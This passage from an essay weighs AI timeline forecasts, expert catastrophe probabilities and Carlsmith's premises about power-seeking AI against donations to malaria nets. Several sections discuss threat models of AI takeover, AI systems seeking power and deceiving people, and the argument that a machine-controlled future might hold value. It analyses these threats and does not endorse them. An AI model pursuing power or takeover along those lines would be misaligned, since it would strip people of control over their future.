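The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (10 November 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, that a company forced to choose between its AI and a staff of the world's best human researchers would keep the AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

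They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI. In informal polls and interviews, employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive.

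Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and they have not worked out why their model was wrong. They were right to revise a forecast that had failed so badly, but the failure is also a reason to doubt that the new forecast is accurate to within a year.

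Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the evidence differently. Data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show it completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, the gap between OpenAI's internal results and the fast forecasts grew between June and October 2026. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the only company METR assessed, which has not published equally detailed figures. So he and METR could both be right about the companies they looked at.

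Other forecasts vary widely. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI) in two to three years. In December 2025 he had said five to ten. He also admits that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written earlier in 2026, Toby Ord forecasts *transformative AI*, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He loosely defines this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress.

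Ord argues that everyone should have a broad range of dates, because informed people disagree and most of them are very uncertain. Kokotajlo's distribution at that time peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, but it had a 10% chance of dates more than about 25 years away. Ord suggests a policymaker would be right to sum this up as having no idea when it will happen.

Surveys give somewhat later dates than the AI Futures Project. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) said 2028, and the general public said 2037. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked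 earlier forecasts against eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, experts less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to move the survey dates somewhat earlier, though eighteen months is a short test.

Older surveys now mainly show how quickly opinion has changed. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and Ord notes that the expected wait shortened by about 30% between the two surveys. A donor today could reasonably assign a substantial probability to such machines arriving in 2027, while also allowing that they may not arrive until the 2040s or later.

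### How likely a catastrophe is

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the most careful recent figures. In May and June 2026 it asked experts how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe so deadly that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. It asked them to suppose either that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, or that by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers:

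| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of the same size, from any cause, by 2100 if progress is rapid. Killing a tenth of humanity is far from extinction, so the same experts' probabilities of extinction ought to be lower. But machines could take permanent control without killing a tenth of us, and that would not count toward these forecasts.

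Some researchers are much more worried. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but journalists are more likely to report alarming estimates, so we can't infer from these three estimates what most researchers think.

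Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if things continue as they are. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and humanity would easily survive that. A donor who hears that experts see a 10% risk of catastrophe therefore needs to know how they define catastrophe.

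### A short future

Even if we accept one of the higher estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, the length of the future we should expect depends heavily on the small chance that we are wrong about the danger. This weakens the argument that our acts can have few effects in the distant future because there probably won't be one.

Suppose someone is 99% confident that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, and 1% confident that the risk is only 0.001%. If the risk stays constant at *r* per century, as in Thorstad's model, humanity's expected future is 1/*r* centuries long.

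| Risk per century | Her credence | Expected centuries if true | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001% | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The total is about 1,005 centuries, and more than 99% of it comes from the hypothesis she thinks is almost certainly false. If she cut her credence in that hypothesis to 0.01%, it would still contribute 10 centuries, about twice as much as the hypothesis she believes.

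Adding a chance of catastrophe in the next few years doesn't change this estimate much. If she gives it a 70% chance, and would hold the credences in the table if we survived, she should still expect about 300 centuries. She would have to be about 99.9% sure of extinction to expect only one. Nobody quoted above is close to that, and the disagreement among forecasters makes such confidence hard to defend.

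A shorter expected future also wouldn't show which acts are good. Suppose the long-run effect of a $7,500 gift to malaria nets could be anywhere from a million lives lost to a million saved. A 70% chance of extinction before those effects occur narrows the expected range to 300,000 in either direction, but the donor still can't tell whether the gift will save or cost lives in the long run. The chance of extinction would have to be above 99.999% before that range became smaller than the one or two children the gift saves now. At that probability, the gift would hardly be worth making for the children's sake either, because a child saved from malaria this year would probably die in the catastrophe a few years later.

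People buy insurance against fires that have much less than a 1% chance of happening. If she refused to base her decision on a 1% possibility because it is so unlikely, she would also have to ignore most asteroid and pandemic risks by the same rule.

### Machines that carry on without us

The idea of a short future fits an asteroid better than an AI takeover. To take over and stay in power without human help, AI systems would have to run power stations, build factories and repair themselves. More energy and material would help with almost any goal they might have, and nearly all of what is within reach is in space. They would therefore have a reason to spread to other stars, and they would survive the journey more easily than we would, so a very long history could follow our extinction.

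That history might contain beings whose lives matter. The systems might be conscious, or they might create conscious minds to do their work or to model other minds. If neither happens, their future has no value, positive or negative. Otherwise, it could be full of happy minds or miserable ones. The systems might also reach other civilisations and treat them better or worse than our descendants would have.

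In the formula Δ*p* × *V* + *S*, *V* is therefore the value of a future under human control minus the value of a future under machines. Suppose we are sure that the human future is good, worth between 10 and 100 units, while the machine future could be worth anything from −50 to +60. The difference then ranges from −50 to +150. Someone sure that humanity should survive an asteroid could still be clueless about whether humans or machines should settle the galaxy.

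Most people would say that human values are our best guide to what is good, so a future controlled by humans should be better by our standards. This is a fair reason to prefer human control, and it might reduce our uncertainty about how the two futures compare. But today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and seem to understand our values well, so one that took over might care about some of the same things we do. Humans have also treated other minds badly when it was profitable, as on factory farms.

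A takeover also needn't kill everyone. The machines might leave some people alive because doing so would take few resources, and those people might live well or badly. For all these reasons, assuming that an AI catastrophe would leave the universe empty makes *V* look much clearer than it is.

### Everything passes through one event

A more promising argument is that the long run matters, but its direction will depend on a question we can already foresee, such as whether AI systems take permanent control or stay under human control. As with any early lock-in, we would then need to trace an act's effects only up to the point when that question is settled.

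Greaves and MacAskill use this argument to answer the worry that nobody can influence the far future. They look for *persistent states*, which are conditions that would last for an extremely long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the simplest example because it is permanent. A permanent world government, or control by AI systems with fixed goals, might be others. If the world could enter either of two such states in the near future, and one is better than the other, making the better one more likely does lasting good.

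They also estimate what this could be worth. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of carefully chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. The spending would then lower the risk by at least one in 100,000. Even on their restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, each $100 would save an expected hundred lives, compared with 0.025 if spent on bed nets.

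Holden Karnofsky makes a similar case by comparing the world to a ship. Some people row, making the world richer and speeding up technological progress, while others steer, trying to foresee dangers and avoid them. He thinks steering matters especially if we are approaching a transition that will fix the ship's course.

#### How long the difference must last

The philosopher Christian Tarsney built a model in 2023 to test how much such arguments depend on persistence. Suppose a grant raises the probability that humanity is in a good state by *p*, and that this state is worth *v* per year more than the alternative. Each year there is also a chance *r* that some outside event wipes out the difference. A later disaster might kill us anyway, for example, or a world that had gone wrong might recover by itself. If *v* stays constant, the expected gain is

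*p* × *v*/*r*.

Tarsney considers a grant of $1 million and deliberately makes *p* tiny, at about 2 in 10¹⁴. Suppose a good world contains 10 billion people, and so produces about 10¹⁰ years of life per year, and that the same money could buy 10,000 years of healthy life by fighting disease. The two options are equally good when 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10¹⁰/*r* equals 10,000, which makes *r* about 2 in 100 million per year. The grant does better only if the difference it makes would last tens of millions of years on average.

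The result changes greatly if humanity spreads through space. A civilisation that expands at a steady speed in all directions fills a sphere, so the number of stars it reaches grows with the cube of time. The gain then increases much faster as *r* falls, and on Tarsney's figures the break-even rate is a little over 1 in 10,000 per year, or roughly 1% a century. A permanent extinction risk of 20% per century would still be far too high. So even with space settlement, the argument from a near event works only if the danger falls afterwards, as Thorstad's formula also requires.

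A larger *p* also helps. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that $1 million lowers the risk by one in 100 million, which is half a million times Tarsney's *p*. With a constant population, the grant would then break even at an *r* of 1% per year. People disagree far more about *p* than about the cost of nets, and nobody has run an experiment that could settle which value is right.

Tarsney points out that we are also uncertain about *r*. If we average over its possible values, the smallest ones contribute most of the gain, just as the 1% hypothesis accounted for nearly all the centuries in the table above. The case for the grant might then rest on very small probabilities of enormous benefits. This is less of a problem if catastrophe is near, since a 10% risk in the next decade is not a small probability. But the result is equally large if *p* is negative. If the grant makes a catastrophe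 more likely, a smaller *r* makes the harm last longer.

#### DiGiovanni's reply

Anthony DiGiovanni considers focusing on lock-in one of the best answers to cluelessness in theory, but he thinks it fails in practice on both outcome robustness and implementation robustness.

He argues that labels for outcomes, such as "space settlement by benevolent humans" and "space settlement by AI that has disempowered humans", are very coarse. Each covers an enormous variety of futures, few of which we have thought about in any detail. The relative value of the two outcomes could depend on whether other civilisations are within reach, or on how early decisions shape the way a civilisation expands. People who try to improve the long run have also repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions, so we should expect to discover more.

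On implementation, he points out that nobody has any experience of shaping the values of a superintelligent system. An attempt to make a takeover less likely can backfire, and it can also change the chance of some other lock-in. Exact knowledge of the probabilities would not be enough to avoid this second problem. Suppose an act lowers the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points. One of the two points goes to a good human future, which we value at 100 units, and the other goes to a permanent dictatorship. If a machine future is worth *X* and the dictatorship *Y*, the act gains

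0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × *Y* − 0.02 × *X*.

If *Y* lies between −50 and +50 and *X* between −20 and +80, the gain ranges from −1.1 to +1.9. So we can't say whether the act helps, even though we know exactly how it changes every probability.

Defenders of the argument can answer that an event a few years away is easier to influence than one a thousand years away. We can test AI systems, see whether a safety method works on them, and try another if it doesn't, whereas someone who donates to buy malaria nets will never learn how the gift affected the year 3000. This advantage is real but smaller than it looks, because experience with today's systems may not carry over to much more capable ones, and because the results also depend on how people react to safety work. The AI Futures Project had been modelling AI progress carefully for years and was still badly surprised within three months. It was predicting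 only the speed of progress, which should be easier than predicting how a grant or a campaign will change what companies and governments do with AI.

DiGiovanni also rejects the idea that we should bet on lock-in because nothing else could matter as much. That bet would make sense if the act could only help or have no effect, but he worries that it could lock in something worse. So even if all the long-run effects depend on one event, the donor still needs separate evidence about *V* and Δ*p*.

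The argument also does little to help the donor to malaria nets, since she still can't tell whether her gift makes the event more or less likely to go well.

### Saving the people alive now

Some people think cluelessness about long-run effects doesn't matter, because an AI catastrophe would kill us and our children. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Lowering the chance that they all die by one in a million saves 8,200 lives in expectation, without counting anyone who might live after them.

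Saving 8,200 people with malaria nets would cost about $37 million at the $4,480 per life that GiveWell estimated in 2018, or about $45 million at around $5,500 per life, which is closer to its more recent estimates. So a one-in-a-million cut in the risk does better than nets if it costs less than that. A cut of a full percentage point would be worth as much as $450 billion spent on nets.

A reduction is available at that price only if the risk is high enough. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion prevents 1% of the catastrophes, and the further assumption that each catastrophe would kill everyone now alive.

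| Chance of catastrophe | Reduction from $1 billion | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | $12,200 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | $1,220 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $122 |

Nets save more people if the risk is 0.1%, but spending on AI safety is more than four times as good if the risk is 1%. The forecasts therefore matter here in a way that they did not for the argument from a short future. Moving from Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figure to the median expert's 10% for a world of rapid progress could change which gift saves more lives.

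That comparison favours AI safety in some ways. The experts' 10% is for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the expected number of deaths could be well below 820 million. A child saved from malaria may also live another sixty years, while the average person alive today has perhaps forty left. And nobody has measured the assumed 1%, whereas researchers have tested nets in randomised trials. But even if these points together cut the benefit tenfold, AI safety would still be well ahead of nets at a 10% risk.

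The argument also has an advantage over the other two. It assumes only that it is bad for people now alive to die in a catastrophe, which hardly anyone doubts. It doesn't depend on the human future being better than a machine future, or good at all.

This argument still assumes that the money lowers the risk. If a gift might do anything from raising the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 in a million to lowering it by one in a million, its expected effect on people now alive ranges from 4,100 deaths to 8,200 lives saved. A higher risk of catastrophe does not rule out the harmful end of this range. It may even widen the range, because a gift that helps the wrong people move faster, or provokes them, does more damage when the danger is close.

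By counting only people now alive, the donor has left out nearly all of the consequences that made her clueless. This is defensible, and it resembles the way Kollin and colleagues would have her set aside effects she can't weigh. But the same choice would have let her give to malaria nets without worrying about the year 3000, so she did not need a catastrophe to justify that choice. If she counts everyone, 8,200 lives are very few compared with the future people whose existence and welfare her gift might affect.

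### Whether short timelines make money go further

Many people who believe AI is near conclude that they should plan mainly for the earliest dates, because fewer people are working on those scenarios and the risk of takeover in them is probably higher, leaving more risk to reduce. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this conclusion. It defines *leverage* as the expected impact of a given strategy if AI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is.

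The model separates two ways to improve the long run. We can make an AI takeover less likely, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover. Or we can make a future without a takeover better, which is worth that improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. A person who looks only at how much risk she can remove leaves out the value of the future without a takeover.

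Forethought compares worlds in which companies fully automate AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Its two authors each estimated the chance that a world without an AI takeover would reach a nearly ideal future. To do so, it would have to avoid a group of fewer than 20 people seizing almost all power, and avoid other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics. It would also need enough people with good values, and those people would have to reason well and cooperate. Multiplying the four probabilities gives these results:

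| Automated AI research by | First author | Second author |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The first author's factors for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but 2035 remains the best of the three dates. If AI arrives very early, one company or government might gain overwhelming power before anyone can respond. If it arrives late, the authors think an authoritarian China is more likely to lead. By their figures, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

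Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition and should concentrate on early dates. Donors may do better to plan for dates nearer 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two. A slower transition would leave time to build organisations and perhaps to hire large numbers of AI researchers that humans still control. Forethought tentatively favours dates more than ten years away for people trying to improve futures in which no takeover occurs, because a takeover is then less likely.

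Supporters of early action can accept the model and still reject the advice to donors. AI safety is probably more neglected now than it ever will be again, and Ord writes in his essay for Forethought that this sometimes matters more than the risk that a project will finish too late. People who worry about AI also have closer links to the leading companies now than they might have with a government project in 2040. But Ord's reasoning also supports slower projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have influence keeps about 80% of its value.

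The probabilities of the scenarios also matter, and leverage is defined to exclude them. Suppose a donor could cut takeover risk equally in either scenario. On the first author's figures, if the donor gives 2027 a 20% chance and 2035 a 40% chance, planning for 2035 is worth more than twice as much. If she reads the November forecasts and changes these probabilities to 50% and 30%, planning for 2027 is worth about 30% more.

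Forethought's authors describe several of their inputs as guesses, and say that on a different day they might have ranked the short timelines first. Their formula also assigns no value to a future under AI control. On the second author's estimate for 2027, a future without a takeover has only 4.4% of the value of a nearly ideal one. If a future under AI control had even 5% of that ideal value, preventing a takeover would make the expected future slightly worse, however soon the takeover was coming.

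## Arguments with many steps

If one expert puts the existential risk from AI at 1% and another at 50%, a donor can't tell from the numbers why the experts disagree. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) broke his forecast into six premises and gave a probability for each, so that critics could say which ones they rejected. Many did, but some rejected the method itself, because multiplying six probabilities nearly always gives a small answer.

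### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who then worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. He calls them *APS systems*, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His premises are about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

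1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
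6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

He gives the third premise only 40% because training against power-seeking might work well, and tests might reveal most problems before anyone uses the systems. He expects smaller accidents to give some warning before a trillion-dollar one, but doubts that every company and government would respond. He gives the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and falls far short of humans losing all control.

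In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He had never claimed that the original figure was very precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers, including Tarsney, Thorstad and Kokotajlo, to review the argument, and Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* links to twelve of their reviews. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises. The table compares the superforecasters' median answers from May 2023 with the answers given by Carlsmith and the three named reviewers.

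| Premise | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 55% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to make safe | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| 4. Great damage | 65% | 40% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| 5. Loss of power | 40% | 50% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
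| Overall | 5% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

Thorstad's overall figure, 0.00002%, was the lowest of the twelve. The highest, more than 77%, came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the median was about 3%. The breakdown helps explain these differences. If Thorstad accepted Carlsmith's figures for the third and fifth premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would rise to 0.7%.

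The sixth premise is about values as much as facts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, gave it a probability of 50%, partly because the systems' values might turn out better than ours. In the formula Δ*p* × *V* + *S*, his doubt is about whether *V* is positive, and learning more about how to control AI would not resolve it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages Trump would have to pass and gave him at most an even chance at each, and six even chances multiply to 1.6%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Even chances at the remaining two would have made his nomination 25% likely, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

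Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Silver made a common mistake, which he describes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* as listing stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains how this goes wrong. People don't adjust the later probabilities enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have already happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a longer list produces a smaller product. Someone who wants a small answer will also be tempted to add stages.

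A simple model shows how much the first mistake can matter. A candidate has a 10% chance of being strong and a 90% chance of being weak. Strong candidates have a 90% chance of passing each stage, and weak ones have a 45% chance. Before the race, her chance of passing any given stage is about 50%, and multiplying that chance across six stages gives 1.5%. Her true chance of passing all six is 6%, because candidates who pass the early stages are more likely to be strong. After four successes, her chance of passing the last two is 59%, compared with the 25% that multiplying the original chances would give.

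Trump's nomination doesn't prove that Silver's 2015 estimate of 2% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen. As Arbital notes, Silver's clearer mistake was to imply that even after winning the first four stages, Trump would have only a 50% chance at each later one.

Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate has the same problem. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he gives the three premises in Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% in all. When he quickly puts numbers on the six premises instead, they multiply to 69%, even though he knew about the fallacy. Carlsmith's own numbers for the three premises multiply to about 5%, the same as for his six, but he chose them to be consistent, so the match is not an independent check.

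### Many ways to fail

Soares also objects to how Carlsmith divides up the possibilities. Carlsmith's argument is *conjunctive*, meaning that a catastrophe requires several things to all happen. Soares thinks survival requires several things to happen, while catastrophe is *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of many failures can cause it.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, So8res (2022) lists some of what must go right to avoid ruin from AGI. Researchers must notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it. A leading company must have time to use the solution, and its managers must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones. Governments must not get in the way, and the company must not leak its technology to less careful rivals. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

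Multiplying the chances of these successes can produce the same mistake in reverse. If survival requires ten things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the product is 11%. But the successes may depend on a common cause, such as how competent people are. Suppose the world has an even chance of being competent, and each thing has a 98% chance of going right if it is and a 62% chance if it isn't. Each thing still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten go right is 41%.

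So8res accepts that the successes are correlated, but thinks we already know that the world is incompetent. He cites the American government's early response to COVID, when it banned private tests. His confidence therefore depends mostly on a judgement about competence, and he says he would change his mind if humanity became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else. One commenter pointed out that the list also leaves out a premise, namely that an early rogue AI would defeat us.

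Another of Soares's examples shows why we have to ask whether each condition is necessary. He imagines that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, with chances of 50%, 75% and 60%. These multiply to 22.5%. Carlsmith replies that we would have some chance of surviving even if at least one of the three were missing. If that chance is 30%, the total chance of survival rises to about 46%.

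### Why multiply at all?

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith adds that some claims really do have many parts, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. We should consider those parts separately, because treating the prediction as a single claim would hide how much has to happen for it to come true. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman likewise defends his own staged estimate of whether cryonics will work, which Yudkowsky had called ridiculous, but he accepts that people can misuse the method.

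Psychologists have found mistakes in both directions. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. About 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail made the description more convincing even though it made it less probable, and a detailed story about an AI takeover could mislead us in the same way.

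In an earlier experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles. Most preferred a bet on seven successes in a row, each with a 90% chance, to a bet on a single draw with a 50% chance, although the first bet had only a 48% chance of winning. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on at least one success in seven tries, each with a 10% chance, although that bet had a 52% chance of winning. They seem to have overestimated the chance of succeeding every time and underestimated the chance of succeeding at least once. This supports Carlsmith's worry about stories with many parts, but also Soares's claim that people underestimate how many ways there are to fail.

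Splitting an event into alternatives can make it seem more likely. Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen American death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. So listing many routes to catastrophe can raise our estimate of its probability, just as listing many requirements can lower it, and we can't avoid bias by preferring one kind of list.

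In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He reached this figure by multiplying the chances he gave to five stages, which were 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%. Defending the estimate, he argued that the chance at each stage already assumed the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of believing a long story without multiplying the chances of its steps.

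Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying this doesn't guarantee that Bentham's Bulldog imagined those worlds vividly enough. He also objected to applying general scepticism at each step. Somebody who gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounded reasonable, would be accepting a 63% chance of doom. Bentham's Bulldog had separately given 8% to people misusing AI, three times the result of his five stages. A donor who looked only at those stages would therefore miss most of the danger that Bentham's Bulldog sees.

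We can also ask forecasters for the probability of the whole argument and compare it with the product of their estimates for the premises. When Good Judgment did this, the superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. The gap could come from the bias that Soares describes. It could also come partly from using medians, since the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. Either way, a fivefold gap is a reason to recheck whether the estimate for some premise was too low, or whether there is a route to the conclusion that the premises leave out.

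### From a grant to a catastrophe averted

Carlsmith says he isn't assessing ways to lower the risk. A donor who accepted his estimate of 5%, or Soares's of 77%, would still have to work out what her money would change, because the steps that lead to a catastrophe are different from those by which a grant would avert one.

Consider a grant of $200,000 to a researcher who wants to detect when AI systems are deceiving people. If there would otherwise be a catastrophe, the grant averts it only if all of these things happen:

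1. The researcher finds a method that works on today's systems.
2. Nobody else would have found it in time.
3. It still works on much more capable systems.
4. The company that builds the first dangerous system uses it.
5. The company's managers keep that system out of use when the test finds deception.
6. No other system then causes a catastrophe anyway.

If each of the six steps has a probability between 50% and 90%, given that the earlier ones succeed, the chance that all six succeed is between 1.6% and 53%. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, as Carlsmith estimates, the grant would lower it by between 0.08 and 2.7 percentage points.

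Both figures are far too high for one small grant. If $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, and the benefit is proportional to the spending, $200,000 prevents 0.0002% of them. Even 1.6% is about 8,000 times that. Yudkowsky thinks people's reluctance to use extreme probabilities makes catastrophe look too unlikely, but it can also make a grant look too good. Someone who knew the field well might give the second step a probability of 1%, because many researchers work on deception, and the sixth 0.1%, because so many other systems could cause a catastrophe.

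But if a failed step costs only the money, none of this makes the grant harmful. However many probabilities we multiply, the product can't fall below zero. Adding a seventh step with a 10% chance would cut the expected benefit to a tenth, and the donor might then do better to buy nets. She would still know that the grant did some good in expectation, as long as the future it protects is good.

### When a failed step does harm

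The steps can also fail in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. If the method stops working on more capable systems and nobody notices, managers might release a dangerous system they would otherwise have held back. Or the method might work and make AI more reliable and profitable, so companies build powerful systems sooner, before anyone can control them.

Preventing one kind of disaster may also make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting powerful models to governments and trusted companies. This might stop criminals or careless developers, but it could help a small group seize power. Spreading the technology more widely would have the opposite advantages and dangers.

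The donor therefore needs to estimate the probability that the donation causes a catastrophe as well as the probability that it averts one. Suppose each probability is between 0.5% and 5%, and that averting a catastrophe has a value of 1,000 units and causing one has a value of −1,000.

| Chance of averting a catastrophe | Chance of causing one | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | +45 |
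| 2% | 2% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 5% | −45 |

If the evidence allows all three rows, she can't say whether the grant does more good than harm. More realistic probabilities would be thousands of times smaller, but they would shrink the possible gains and losses equally, so she still couldn't say. Raising the stakes wouldn't help either, because both paths end in an event of the same size.

The donor might object that identical ranges are suspiciously convenient, and that careful people can give more precise estimates. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman has found that rounding forecasters' probabilities to coarser values makes them less accurate. This is a good reason to write down exact numbers where we can check them and learn from mistakes. But his forecasters answered questions about world politics that were soon resolved, and the donor will never learn whether her grant averted a catastrophe.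 The ranges also don't have to match. If the benefit path has a chance between 1% and 5% and the harm path between 0.5% and 4%, the expected value still runs from −30 to +45.

Knowing how the two probabilities are related would help more. Both might depend mainly on how influential the research turns out to be. If the benefit path were twice as likely as the harm path on every probability function in her representor, the grant would be worth making even if the chance of harm could be anywhere from 0.25% to 2.5%. The expected value would then range from +2.5 to +25. So she needs evidence that the benefit is more likely than the harm, even if she can't estimate either probability accurately.

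She could also look for work that does little damage if it fails. If she could show that the chance of causing a catastrophe was below 0.5%, the grant would be good on every function, because the chance of averting one is at least that high. Or she could show that the harm would be less than a tenth as large as a full catastrophe, since with the original ranges the harm path could be up to ten times as likely as the benefit path. Both are claims about one particular grant, and a high estimate of AI risk doesn't support either of them.

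### Trusting short arguments

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has suggested a way to avoid tracing so many effects. Every step in an argument is another chance to be wrong, so we should give less credence to effects that depend on long arguments. If our credence falls quickly enough with each step, the simplest effects account for most of an act's expected value, and we can probably think of most of them after a reasonable amount of research. An act with a good simple argument behind it should then be good overall.

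Anthony DiGiovanni agrees that simple arguments hold across an unusually wide range of circumstances. But he points out that there may be many complex effects, which could together matter more than the simple one even if each is unlikely. To ignore them, we would need a reason to think they roughly cancel out, or a limit on how much they could add up to. He thinks unawareness leaves us with neither, because we haven't conceived of most of these effects and the ones we discover often point in a particular direction.

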